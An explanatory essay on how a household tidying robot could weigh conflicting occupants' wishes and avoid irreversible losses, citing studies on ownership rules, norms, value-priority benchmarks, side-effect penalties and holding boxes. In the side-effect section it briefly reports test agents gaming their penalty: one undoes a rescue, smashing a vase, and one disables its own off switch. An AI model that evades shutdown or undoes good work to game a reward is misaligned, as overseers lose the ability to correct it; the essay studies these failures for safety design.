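The account-holder rule is the easiest to build because the robot has to recognise only one person and never receives contradictory orders. Everyone also knows who to complain to. The drawback is that buying the robot doesn't give Maya authority over Ines's receipt.

Research on smart homes with several users, including Geeng and Roesner's *Who's In Control?* (2019), suggests how this rule would work in practice. *We Just Use What They Give Us*, which draws on an online survey and interviews, distinguishes "pilot" users, who introduce new functions to the home, from "passenger" users, who don't. It found that this division is common in shared households. It also found that smart homes reflect their pilots' values and that passengers find it harder to make the devices part of their daily lives. A participant in *Control in Context* (2026), a study of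 how people manage such homes, said their wife could not change a routine they had added in the app.

*Resisting or Embracing the Smart Home?*, a doctoral thesis that includes home tours and interviews with 26 people in 15 households, found that installing and managing the technology seemed to be mainly men's work. The account-holder rule would therefore often let the pilot decide about everybody's belongings because he likes setting up gadgets. A passenger who finds the pilot's thermostat setting too cold can put on a jumper, but would find it harder to work around a robot that keeps moving their things.

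Some people believe that buying a machine entitles them to its obedience. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) describes an earlier poll about self-driving cars, in which people justified protecting passengers first by saying, "I bought the car. It should protect me." The Open Roboethics initiative, the think tank that ran that poll, then asked about care robots.

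Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses to a poll about two cases. In one, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things herself, tells the robot to bring her a drink although her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. In the other, Jack, who is severely obese and has recently had a stroke, orders junk food. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should always obey also said that a robot owned by someone else should never obey. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether the decision should depend on who owns the robot.

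The contrast suggests that ownership of the robot influences people's judgements more than they think it should, though most respondents were presumably readers of a robotics site, and both cases concern a patient's own health, not other people's things. One respondent wrote, "People should be able to do whatever they want with their property." That principle decides Emma's case in favour of whoever owns the robot, but in a shared room it supports Leo as much as Maya, because the robot is her property and the model is his.

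Other respondents proposed compromises, such as a robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys, or one that the patient and doctor program together. The second would suit Maya's household too, since the four of them could agree on some limits before the robot's first day.

### Voting, adding up and protecting the worst-off

A majority vote gives everyone an equal say, and people only have to state which option they prefer. But it doesn't account for how strongly they feel. Ines would be content with clearing half and Leo would be miserable with a clear table, yet their votes count the same. Leo also loses every evening if the same four people keep voting on the same question.

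Adding up the ratings accounts for how strongly people feel, provided that a 7 from Maya means as much as a 7 from Leo, which nobody can check. It also rewards exaggeration. Clearing the table beats clearing half by only three points, so Leo could reverse the result by rating the half-cleared table 9 instead of 5. If everyone then gave their favourite a 10 and everything else a 0, clearing the table would get 30 points, leaving it alone 10 and clearing half 0, so the totals would only count first choices, as a vote does.

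In this example, protecting the worst-off person lowers the total only from 27 to 24 and raises the lowest rating from 0 to 5. But one person can control the result by being hard to please. If Leo claimed that a half-cleared table was worth only 1 to him, leaving the table alone would have the highest minimum (Maya's 2). He would get the option he truly rates at 9, and the other three would get their least favourite. Even with honest ratings, the rule puts a single extra point for the worst-off person ahead of any amount of other people's satisfaction.

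One way to discourage exaggeration is to give each occupant the same number of points to use over a month, so that Leo has to save his for the evenings that matter to him. Taking turns is simpler and works well for choices like how to arrange the cushions, but it works badly for the model, because if the robot takes it apart on Maya's evening, Leo can't protect it on his.

All these rules need ratings, and few families would fill in a form every evening to provide them. The robot could try to estimate the ratings, but the preference models described earlier predict only where one person would put a thing, not how much that person would mind if it went somewhere else.

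### Vetoes and zones

If owners can veto changes to their own things, the robot doesn't need to collect ratings. Leo can simply object, so he doesn't have to exaggerate, and no one can outvote him. But the robot has to know who owns each thing, and when a thing has several owners, any one of them can block a change that the rest want.

The more serious problem is that a veto lets people occupy shared space by leaving things in it. If Leo's bricks cover the table for a month, the others have nowhere to eat. Ines could likewise occupy the hall by keeping six boxes there. A household could solve this by letting a veto last longer for some actions than for others. Leo's veto on taking the model apart could last as long as he likes, but his veto on moving it could end at dinner time, when someone would carry it to his room in one piece.

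Zones are even easier for a robot to follow, since it mostly needs to track its own location. People also ask for similar limits. For *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues had 36 people from 15 American households, aged 3 to 67, design privacy features for a shared robot. In a laboratory that resembled a living room, a researcher used a remote-controlled wheeled robot to act out their ideas. Each household marked on a plan of its own home where the robot could go. Almost all the households suggested limiting where or when it could operate.

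Some families could not agree on limits for the robot. One mother suggested sending it into her children's rooms to bother or monitor them, and her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off. The mother imagined them "going back and forth" and wondered who should be able to switch it on and off. Two brothers thought the robot shouldn't wait in the living room, because their father was always there and wouldn't like it, and suggested charging it in the basement. Another father felt that planning his routine around the robot's schedule would be like being "held hostage" at home.

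Li and colleagues recommend personal profiles that other users can't open, and a guest mode in which visitors can't give the robot tasks unless the household allows it. These features would help the robot recognise who is speaking and what that person may see, but they don't determine what it should do when two people with equally valid profiles give opposite orders. One household raised this question and asked whether there should be a hierarchy of control, but the study does not answer it. The study also concerned privacy, not belongings, and its participants were imagining life with the robot after one session of up to two hours.

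### Children and lodgers

Whose ratings count can matter more than how the robot combines them. If the household decides that a ten-year-old gets no say, the totals become 27 for clearing, 9 for leaving and 19 for clearing half. The lowest ratings become 8, 2 and 6. Clearing the table then wins under every rule that uses ratings, including the one meant to protect the worst-off, because the child it would have protected is no longer counted.

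There are good reasons not to give children an equal vote. Parents are responsible for the home, and three small children could outvote them and leave no clear floor. Six of the eight households with children in Li and colleagues' study discussed parental controls. Parents of young children wanted to disable the robot's screen or its conversation, while parents of older children preferred to require permission for sensitive tasks and to be able to review what the child had done with the robot.

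These controls limit what a child can tell the robot to do, but they don't justify leaving the child unprotected from other people's instructions. Leo could keep his veto over the model, for instance, without being able to give the robot orders.

A lodger is in nearly the opposite position. Ines is an adult who can speak for herself, but the family she lives with will often agree among themselves, and she may hesitate to quarrel with the people she rents from. She has a weaker claim than Maya to decide where the family's plates go, but her claims to her own room and her own receipt are as strong as anybody's. A veto and a zone are more useful to her than an equal say about the table, because they protect her without requiring her to win a vote.

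Evidence on this is limited. The households in Li and colleagues' study were couples, parents with their children and one pair of sisters, so none had to consider someone who lived in the home but wasn't family.

### Ten norms for a household robot

A designer can also rank kinds of reasons instead of ranking people. *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019), by Li, Milani and colleagues, lists ten norms for domestic robots. The table adds an example of each from Maya's household.

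| Norm | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Protect people from danger | Picking up bricks that someone could slip on |
| Consideration | Consider people's feelings | Leaving Leo's model whole |
| Privacy | Protect people's privacy | Staying out of Ines's room while she changes |
| Security | Keep sensitive information safe | Not sending a picture of Tom's bill to anyone |
| Efficiency | Finish the task efficiently | Putting everything into one box |
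| Compliance | Obey social rules | Not clearing plates while people are eating |
| Command | Follow the owner's commands | Clearing the table because Maya said so |
| Accommodation | Adapt to what people are doing | Wiping around Ines's tea |
| Honesty | Tell the truth | Admitting that it broke the model |
| Loyalty | Serve the owner's interests | Tidying Maya's things first |

In "command" and "loyalty", "owner" means the robot's owner. None of the ten norms requires the robot to respect the owners of other things. Consideration and social rules cover some of this indirectly, but a robot could follow all ten norms as written and still throw out a receipt whose importance it didn't recognise.

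The researchers asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China about 15 situations in which some of these norms conflict. For each situation, respondents rated how much they agreed with two or three possible actions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers also varied details, such as whether an emergency was a burst pipe or a fire. They published results for six of the situations, none of which involves tidying.

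In one of these, which bears on the account-holder rule, the robot has witnessed an accident for which its owner may be responsible, and an investigator wants evidence. Respondents gave the highest average rating (5.40) to providing the evidence only if the owner says so, ahead of always telling the truth (4.71) and speaking up only when it helps the owner (3.95). Americans rated truthfulness lower when the owner was at fault. People apparently want a robot to obey its owner even when that conflicts with honesty, but respondents were imagining themselves as the owner, not as the other person in the accident. That person is in much the same position as Ines when Maya gives the orders.

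No fixed ranking of the norms fits all the answers. If an emergency happened while they were in the bathroom, Americans preferred that the robot come straight in (5.35, against 4.32 for knocking first), while Chinese respondents slightly preferred that it knock (4.79, against 4.56). Both groups were more willing to let it enter without knocking for a fire than for a burst pipe. They differed most over a dinner guest who might be allergic to a dish. Both preferred that the robot quietly tell the host, but doing nothing out of good manners scored 1.66 in the United States and 4.21 in China. Li, Milani and colleagues suggest that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously. The Chinese respondents were also about ten years younger on average, so culture may not explain all of the differences.

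The researchers conclude that a robot should work out which norms matter in a given situation instead of following a fixed order of priority. A household might still want to fix part of that order, for example by putting people's feelings before speed.

### Whether models keep to a chosen priority

In *ROBOT VALUES*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built 8,707 household scenes to test whether a robot's planner would respect such a choice. Each scene has a picture from the robot's point of view, a task description and, on average, about seven possible actions, for a total of 59,612.

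Language models wrote the scenes. To vary them, Han and colleagues gave the models details about real respondents to the World Values Survey, such as their country, age and household size, and specified a room and a time of day. For each scene, a model proposed 17 actions, one for each value on a list that combined Li, Milani and colleagues' ten norms with eight values from other robotics research (privacy was in both). Models then wrote how each person affected would react to each action and extracted from those reactions the value that the action served. An image generator drew each scene. Automatic checks and one author's roughly 30-hour inspection of the pictures removed nearly half of the original 16,000 scenes.

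In one scene, the robot is clearing a storage area to make space for a new shelving unit, putting boxes and other items into bins for donation or disposal. It comes back with an empty bin while a woman is absorbed in the mementos in an open box. Loading the next box would be more efficient, but waiting or asking her what she wants to keep would be more considerate and accommodating. The things are hers, so an owner's veto would protect the box she is looking through, but it wouldn't settle whether the robot should keep emptying the room around her.

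Han and colleagues gave the scenes to ten vision-language models used in robotics and first asked for the most appropriate action. They summarised the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each value i a weight wᵢ so that

P(i preferred to j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If safety had a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 1, a model would choose the safe action over the private one three times out of four. Safety and accommodation scored consistently high, while privacy and the security of information scored low for several models. This is not necessarily a mistake, since the collection has no correct answers to this question, and in some scenes safety probably should come first. But it is a concern for Tom's letter, because a planner that gives privacy little weight may well put it face up in the hall.

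The researchers then told the models which value to favour. An answer counted as correct if the chosen action served that value.

| Value the model was told to favour | Correct, range over ten models | Correct, average | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one behind its usual choice | 65–80% | 74% | about 35% |
| A different one | 13–25% | 19% | about 20% |

When the instruction went against a model's usual preference, the model chose the wrong action about 80% of the time, no better than picking at random. The instruction did have some effect, because a model that ignored it and repeated its usual choice would almost never have been right, but the models often switched to another wrong action. Misunderstanding explains only part of this. Even when a model could correctly name the value an action served, it was right in only 16% to 29% of these cases. More specific descriptions of the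 value raised this range slightly, to between 16% and 31%.

Training helped much more. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on 70% of the scenes, its accuracy on conflicting instructions in new scenes rose from 18% to 78%. The new scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, so the 78% figure may overstate how well the model would do in a real home. The same training raised accuracy only from 48% to 53.5% on a test in which models choose between written responses to people's questions.

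The models were also mostly small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers left out general-purpose commercial models, and running Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on all the scenes would have been too slow and expensive. Leading models may follow such instructions far better. But the results show that a company can't assume a household's priorities will take effect just because somebody typed them into the prompt.

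The choice between the rules depends partly on whether a program can enforce them outside the robot's AI model. It can enforce a veto or a zone by removing forbidden moves from the list before the AI model chooses, so "take Leo's model apart" is never an option. It cannot do this for "put feelings before efficiency", because someone or something first has to judge which actions hurt feelings.

### Coggins's troubles with norms

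Even a robot that followed a household's norms perfectly might not treat the people who live there well. Coggins and a co-author argue this in a chapter of the thesis cited earlier. They say people follow norms because others expect them to, whether or not the norms are good. The chapter lists seven problems with robots that comply with norms, of which paternalism, the tyranny of the majority and outdated norms matter most in a shared home.

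Paternalism arises because somebody has to choose the robot's norms, and will choose what they think is good for other people. Coggins gives the example of a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. Its users have to watch their language, although swearing harms nobody and should be their choice. A robot with a factory-set rule against toys on tables would impose its maker's idea of a proper home on families who don't mind toys there. Parents may make many decisions for a ten-year-old like Leo that adults may not make for each other, so paternalism is more objectionable towards Ines than towards him. Maya would not be justified in setting the robot to correct Ines's habits in her own room just because the room looks better afterwards.

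Users could choose the norms themselves, but Coggins argues that a vote can leave 49% of them with a robot they think behaves badly. Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem, because widely held norms can be what John Stuart Mill called "dead dogma", which people accept only because nobody questions it. In Maya's home, requiring all four to agree would stop the adults from imposing a new rule on Leo, but it would also let any one of them keep an old rule in place.

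Coggins recommends the political philosopher John Rawls for ways to restrain majorities. Rawls argued that a vote should not override certain basic liberties, and an owner's veto does something similar on a much smaller scale. The veto protects Leo's model, but it doesn't give him a table where he can spread out and build. He still has to persuade the others to agree to that, or get a table of his own.

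Votes can also misrepresent what people want. Coggins describes pluralistic ignorance, in which people go along with a norm because each wrongly believes that the others support it. In one study, many students disliked heavy drinking but joined in because they thought they were the only ones who disliked it. Perhaps Tom rated the clear table 9 because he assumed that everyone else wanted it. If his honest rating were 5, the total for clearing would fall from 27 to 23, and clearing half would win with 24. People would be less likely to go along with the others in this way if they gave their ratings privately.

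Others are more optimistic about norms. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* argues that norms give people guidance, predictability and coordination. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Matthias Scheutz, who has studied human-robot interaction for decades, prefers "norm alignment" to "value alignment" as a description of the problem. Coggins agrees that norms help people coordinate, and does not want researchers to give up on norm-following robots. Predictability matters a good deal in a shared home. If Ines knows that the robot clears the table at ten every night, she can pick up her receipt before then, even if she thinks the rule is silly.

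A household also cannot avoid these problems by having no norms for the robot. A robot that never touched anything without everyone's agreement would in effect give control of the table to whoever put things on it first.

Predictability becomes a disadvantage when the household changes. Coggins points out that people often drop norms without announcing it, as many Europeans did when they stopped shaking hands within weeks at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. An early departure from a norm looks like a breach of it. If Leo leaves his model out for three evenings and nobody complains, he may be breaking the rule about the table, or the family may be giving it up. A robot that adapts too slowly will enforce a rule that nobody wants any more, while one that adapts too quickly will treat a single untidy week as a change in the rules.

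The households in Li and colleagues' study expected their preferences to change as they got used to the robot, and parents expected to change the controls as their children grew up. One reply to Coggins is therefore to give each rule an end date and review it early if someone moves in or out. The rule about the table might run until the end of the school term, when Leo may have finished the model or Ines may have found a flat of her own.

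## Which moves can be undone, and when may anything be thrown away?

If the robot threw away Ines's receipt in March under a bad rule about the table, the household can drop the rule at the end of term in July, but that won't bring the receipt back. A robot that is unsure what people want can limit such losses by choosing moves that someone can reverse. "Reversible" has several meanings, though, and in ordinary housework a move is often reversible in one sense but not in another.

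### Possible, cheap or likely to be undone

A move can be undone if some sequence of actions would restore the earlier arrangement. *Do-Undo Bench* (2025), a test of how well image-generating models understand actions, uses this sense. Opening a drawer can be undone by closing it, but cutting paper normally can't be undone. A move is easy to undo if restoring the arrangement takes little time, money or effort. It is likely to be undone if somebody will notice and put things right while they still can. The table gives rough judgements for five acts, from the safest to the most dangerous.

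| Act | Is it possible to undo? | At what cost? | Will somebody do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting a mug along the table | Yes | Seconds | Yes, when someone next wants the mug |
| Sorting a pile of papers | Yes, if anyone knows the old order | Minutes with a photograph, perhaps hours without | Only if the owner remembers the order |
| Taking apart Leo's model | Yes, if every brick survives | Hours of Leo's time | Perhaps not, if he loses heart |
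| Binning a receipt | Yes, until the lorry comes | Seconds | Probably not, because Ines has to miss it in time |
| Washing a wool jumper on a hot cycle | No | The price of a new jumper | No |

The receipt's ranking changes most between the columns. It ranks with the mug on effort alone, because anyone can lift it out of the bin in seconds. But in practice binning it is nearly as final as felting the jumper, because Ines would have to notice it was gone, think of the bin and look there before collection day.

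People may also notice a move and leave it in place. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a language model to simulate an occupant, and instructs it to sometimes correct the robot, sometimes go along with it and sometimes skip what the person had planned. One reason the model generates for going along is that undoing the robot's move and then moving the object again would be wasteful. This reason comes from a model rather than from real people, but it is plausible. If Tom leaves his laptop where the robot put it, he may just think moving it isn't worth the effort.

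### Counting what the robot can still reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned the first two senses into a number. Their program receives a reward for its task, minus a penalty for side effects. They chose a penalty over a ban because some tasks need irreversible steps, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. The penalty is a constant times

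d(current; baseline) = the average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

A state is a complete description of the world, and R(x; s) measures how easily the robot can get from state x to state s, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). The baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. Because of the max in the penalty, only states that are harder to reach than they would be from the baseline add to it.

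Suppose only the receipt changes, and that it can be on the table, in a drawer, in the bin or collected by the lorry. Without discounting, R is 1 for a state the robot can reach and 0 for one it can't. The robot can reach all four states from the table, the drawer or the bin, but after collection it can reach only "collected". With the table as the baseline, the drawer and the bin therefore both score 0 and collection scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/4, so binning the receipt counts as harmless on this version of the measure until the lorry has taken it.

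Discounting makes distant states count as harder to reach. R becomes γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the robot needs to reach the state and γ is a number slightly below 1. Say γ is 0.9, each move between table, drawer and bin takes one step, and collection is one step from the bin.

| Where the receipt is | R to table | R to drawer | R to bin | R to collected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
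| Table (baseline) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Drawer | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.025 |
| Bin | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.025 |
| Collected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

The score now includes the effort of undoing a move, so even the drawer gets a small penalty. But the bin gets the same score as the drawer. If digging the receipt out of the bin took three steps instead of one, the bin's score would rise to 0.11, still far below 0.70.

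The table doesn't show that a receipt in the bin will disappear if nobody does anything. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this through their choice of baseline, the state with which the program compares the world, and it took them several attempts. If the baseline is the starting state, the program has an incentive to stop people from changing anything. In a simulated sushi bar, such a program took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the program never acted, it has an incentive to undo the good it has done. In another test, it earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to be smashed. A robot that has just saved a receipt from the bin could drop it in again for the same reason.

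The penalty is therefore measured against a world in which the robot skipped only its latest action. This creates a new gap. If the robot has already binned the receipt and is idle when the lorry comes, the receipt disappears in both worlds and the penalty is 0. To close the gap, the program simulates both worlds forward with the robot idle and compares them over the whole future, giving later moments less weight. In the receipt example without discounted reachability, binning the receipt n steps before collection then incurs a penalty of 3/4 × γⁿ, where γ is now the weight on the future. With one step per hour and γ at 0.99, the penalty is 0.46 two days before collection and 0.74 an hour before. The robot now incurs the penalty while someone can still save the receipt, provided it knows when the lorry comes.

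In small grid worlds, an agent using this version left the sushi alone, kept the vase safe and avoided pushing a box into a corner from which it could never be moved. A simpler measure, based only on whether the baseline could still be reached, failed with the box because it gave every irreversible change the same maximum penalty.

The exact calculation compares every pair of states, so it does not scale to a home. Even four objects and six receptacles give about 1.7 million pairs of arrangements. Twenty objects in the same six receptacles give about 3.7 quadrillion arrangements, before counting pairs.

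Weighting all states equally is a worse problem for disposal. If a used napkin can be in the same four places as the receipt, there are 16 joint states. Throwing away the napkin puts 12 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4. Throwing away the receipt afterwards removes only three of the remaining four, for a penalty of 3/16. Without discounting, the penalty shrinks with each item thrown away, so the robot is penalized little for discarding the receipt if the napkin goes first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for the states from people, which would help if someone told the robot that receipts matter.

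### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers often specify a robot's goal wrongly and correct it later. A correction is useless if the robot has already destroyed what the right goal needed. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the program a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

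adjusted reward = reward − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(nothing))

Qᵢ is the best score the program could achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking the action or after doing nothing. The constant λ sets how cautious the program is.

Suppose a robot could score 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, a total of 24. Putting the receipt in a drawer changes the scores to 9, 8 and 6, and sending it away with the lorry changes them to 0, 8 and 5. The changes add up to 1 for the drawer and 11 for the lorry. The penalty is this sum divided by 24 and multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, the penalties are 0.03 and 0.31. If a clear table is worth 1 either way, the drawer scores 0.97 after the penalty and the lorry scores 0.69.

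The auxiliary goals don't have to include the right one. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and in their grid worlds as few as five were enough to prevent side effects, presumably because losing options makes most goals harder to achieve. The value of λ matters more. When it was above 1, the program never finished its task, which for a tidying robot would mean leaving the table as it was.

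The penalty deliberately applies to gains in options as well as losses, because a program that disables its own off switch gains options and becomes harder for people to correct. But it would also penalize a robot for clearing a table, since that creates options too. The penalty can also miss delayed harm. In one test, a version that compared outcomes only one step ahead disabled the off switch, because the effect came later than that. The versions with a model of their world looked nine steps ahead, so with hourly steps they would still miss a lorry that was two days away.

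Both methods measure what the robot can do, which may differ from what Ines can do. If the robot puts her receipt on top of a tall wardrobe, the score hardly changes because the robot can quickly fetch it down, but Ines needs a ladder. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) come closer to what a shared home needs. They define side effects by their effect on what other agents can do, and compute plans that keep those effects small. They tested this in symbolic planning problems, where the program has a full list of facts and actions.

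### What has followed

Later work has done more to refine these measures than to bring them into homes. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, shows that relative reachability and attainable utility are two cases of one general formula that adds up differences in value. It also finds that a later method, which preserves the ability to carry out possible future tasks, is equivalent to relative reachability when each action has only one possible outcome. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that the program adjusts as it goes, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This guarantee is less useful for irreplaceable belongings than for mugs, because a 1% rate still permits the loss of a wedding ring.

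Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that all three methods need a warm-up period to learn their values. A robot that warmed up in Maya's home could do damage before learning to avoid it, and one that warmed up elsewhere might have learned values that don't suit her home. They also point out that the methods assume a fully observable world and don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. They ran no experiments, but the first two points follow from how the methods work, and a home with closed drawers is not fully observable.

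Other researchers have tried to learn reversibility from experience, in one case by using a classifier to estimate which of two moments in a recording came first. A probability near 0.5 suggests that the change happens in both directions, and one near 1 suggests that it is one-way. In recordings from a home, mugs would move between cupboard and table all day, whereas receipts would go into bins and rarely come out. The classifier estimates how likely people are to undo a move, which relative reachability doesn't measure, so it would flag the binned receipt even though the robot could still retrieve it.

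However, as Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) point out in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, the classifier can't tell an object that has fallen out of reach from one resting safely on a shelf, because both look the same from one moment to the next. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the approach for using one threshold for every action and for offering no way to take back a mistake. Its own program keeps a running estimate of how reversible each action has proved within a set number of steps, and adds an explicit rollback.

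Shaik and Venkataraman built a set of simulated tasks to test such methods. The tasks cover five kinds of irreversible event: an object falls off the table, a motor burns out, an item lands in a gap that neither of two arms can reach, loose grains scatter, or the robot does things in the wrong order, such as taping up a box before filling it. To check whether a situation is recoverable, the simulator saves it, tries to get back to the start, and then restores the saved situation, which is impossible in a real home.

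Programs that trained without anyone resetting the scene kept getting stuck. For a simulated arm moving a cube, the share of runs that ended with the cube out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the target moved closer to the table's edge. With a shelf below the edge to catch the cube, no runs ended that way. A safety monitor predicted the falls almost perfectly, but at the most dangerous setting tested, 95% of cubes still fell because they were already sliding and the arm couldn't get in front of them. A holding box for discarded belongings works much like the shelf, because a mistake can still be undone.

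The researchers also asked a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, whether situations were recoverable. It scored 0.52 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal features scored above 0.95, so those features contained the information, but such classifiers did not transfer to very different tasks. Qwen2-VL is from 2024 and current models may answer better, but a designer should still test a planner's judgement of what it can undo before relying on it. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) reduces the labelling needed to train such a classifier. Everything after an irreversible step is also irreversible, so only the first bad moment in a recording needs a label. The paper's robot then uses the classifier to decide when to call a person.

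### Photographs, logs and an undo command

To undo a move, a robot must carry out a new task, which can also fail, whereas a word processor restores a saved state. The position paper *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that cancelling a task does not undo what the robot has already done. If Maya shouts "stop" while the robot is carrying a full vase, the robot still has to put the vase down somewhere.

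*Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation* (Maggio, Shaikewitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well a real robot puts things back. A wheeled robot with arms mapped five furnished scenes, including a living room and an office. A researcher then swapped some of the objects, and the robot had to restore the original arrangement. It detected that 20 out of 20 missing objects were gone and found 18, but picked up only nine. It therefore returned at most nine, even though an operator stepped in when a failure would have ended the run.

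In *ReuseMem*, Kang, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested memory on a smaller scale, with a robot arm at a table. The robot watched a scene without knowing what anyone would later ask, and people then moved the objects. With its learned memory, it returned a case to its original place in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 60% when it used evenly spaced pictures from the recording and 20% with no memory. For toys, the figures were 85%, 75% and 45%. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials when the target was in plain view, so it was skilled enough and mostly needed a good record of the original scene.

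With an 85% success rate for each object, a robot has about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of restoring all ten things on a table, assuming each return succeeds independently. An undo command is therefore convenient for small moves but doesn't justify risky ones. It also needs a rule for changes made since the move. If Tom has put his dinner where the post used to be, the robot should not put the post back on top of it.

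If the robot takes a photograph before each change, a person can use it to put things back even when the robot can't. Photographs are most useful when the arrangement itself holds information, as with Leo's sorted bricks or Tom's pile of papers. One picture from above won't show the order of the sheets in a pile, so the robot would have to photograph the sheets as it lifted them. Anyone who can open the album may also see Tom's letter, which is a reason to store the photographs in the home and let each owner see only those of their own things.

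A log should record what the robot moved, from where to where, when and on whose instructions. Written summaries seem to be a poor substitute for the original observations. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) compared ways for a robot to remember where things are as routines change. The robot searched better with access to raw past sightings than with written summaries, and a model that could read the sightings did no better when it also wrote summaries. Entries can also be wrong. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that was interrupted while rinsing a cloth, where an entry of "cleaned" would not prove that the paint was gone. Similarly, an entry of "receipt returned to table" needs a second photograph to confirm it.

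### Losses that a replacement does not make good

None of these records can bring back a thing that has left the house. For many things this hardly matters, because the owner can buy another. If the robot throws out Maya's half-used roll of tape, she is owed a new roll. Other things matter because of their history. If the robot throws out the mug Ines's grandmother drank from, an identical one from a shop won't replace it.

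Belk's 1988 article *Possessions and the Extended Self* argues that possessions are a major part of people's identities as well as a reflection of them. On this view, throwing away someone's things without asking may take away part of how they understand who they are. The market price of the things is a poor measure of that loss.

The clearest evidence comes from people for whom the attachment is unusually strong. Hoarding disorder, a persistent difficulty in parting with possessions, affects an estimated 2.5% of people. Parker, Waddington and Gregory (2026), in *Exploring experiences of forced clearances in people with hoarding difficulties*, interviewed nine people in the UK whose possessions others had cleared out against their will. Family members had done it in four cases, and councils, housing associations or a repossession in the other five. On a questionnaire about distress from the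 event, seven of the nine scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, one of them 37 years after the clearance. (The researchers note that losing possessions would not count as a qualifying event for the formal diagnosis.)

One participant said, "I've lost part of myself", and described losing the only reminder of a friend or relative who had died. Some participants responded by acquiring more things. The participant with the lowest distress score, 0, recognised that the relative had meant well but had still driven around looking in bins for the missing things. Good intentions may therefore soften the loss without reducing the person's wish to get the things back.

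The study is small, relies on participants' memories, and recruited mainly through support groups, so it cannot show how common such reactions are. It also cannot show how people without the disorder would feel about a robot that threw out one drawer's contents. It is directly relevant to families who might buy a robot to deal with a relative's clutter, since family members carried out four of these clearances. *Can Occupational Therapy Address the Occupational Implications of Hoarding?* adds that a decluttered home may no longer represent the person who lives in it. This resembles the complaint in Coggins's account of housework that care home residents could not arrange their own rooms.

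Having a say in what is discarded seems to change the experience a great deal. Dozier, Young and Camilleri (2020), in *Affective Response During a Sorting Task for Geriatric Hoarding*, visited eight older adults with hoarding disorder and asked them to spend 15 minutes deciding which of their own things to keep. Four did not complete the task because they didn't want to discard anything. The other four sorted 53 items on average and discarded 24, and their distress ratings fell by an average of 40 points. Because these four were willing to discard things, comparing them with people subjected to forced clearance isn't a fair test. But their results show that people who find it severely difficult to discard things can sometimes part with nearly half of what they look at, and feel less distressed afterwards, when they make the decision themselves.

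### A holding box with a time limit

Instead of discarding an item, the robot can put it in a holding box until a person decides what to do with it. If nobody notices at first that the item is missing, its owner can still get it back later, even if the robot misjudged what it was or whose it was. Ines can look for her receipt in the box instead of searching the bins.

The time limit is the difficult part. Without one, things keep accumulating in the box. The number of things in it is roughly the number that arrive each day times the number of days they stay, so five doubtful things a day make 35 with a one-week limit and 150 with a 30-day limit. A short limit keeps the box usable but may run out while the owner is away. If the limit is one week and Ines spends a fortnight with her parents, her receipt will be gone before she gets home.

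What happens to the box's contents at the end of the holding period matters more than how long the period lasts. If someone empties the box into the bin by default, the owner's silence counts as permission, and the box has only postponed the loss. Relative reachability would not discourage this. With hourly steps and γ at 0.99, putting a receipt in a box that someone empties after 30 days scores about 0.0005, because the formula gives little weight to a loss 720 hours away, even though the loss is just as permanent. A safer design starts the holding period once the owner has seen what is in the box, and returns anything still undecided at the end to the owner's room. That would burden Ines with some clutter, but only from her own belongings.

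The box suits paper, clothes and small objects, but not food that will spoil, such as a half-eaten sandwich, or anything dangerous to leave within a child's reach. It is for things that the robot takes for rubbish but that nobody has thrown away. The robot should not move private papers from the recycling to the box, because someone may have put them there to get rid of them.

### If the robot never throws anything away

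One objection to all this caution is that it leaves the home full of rubbish. *Reactance, Decisional Procrastination, and Hesitation* reviews studies that link clutter to stress, lower life satisfaction and a lower quality of life. These are correlations, and people who are already unhappy may tidy less. Even so, few families would pay for a robot that asked them about every banana skin before throwing it away.

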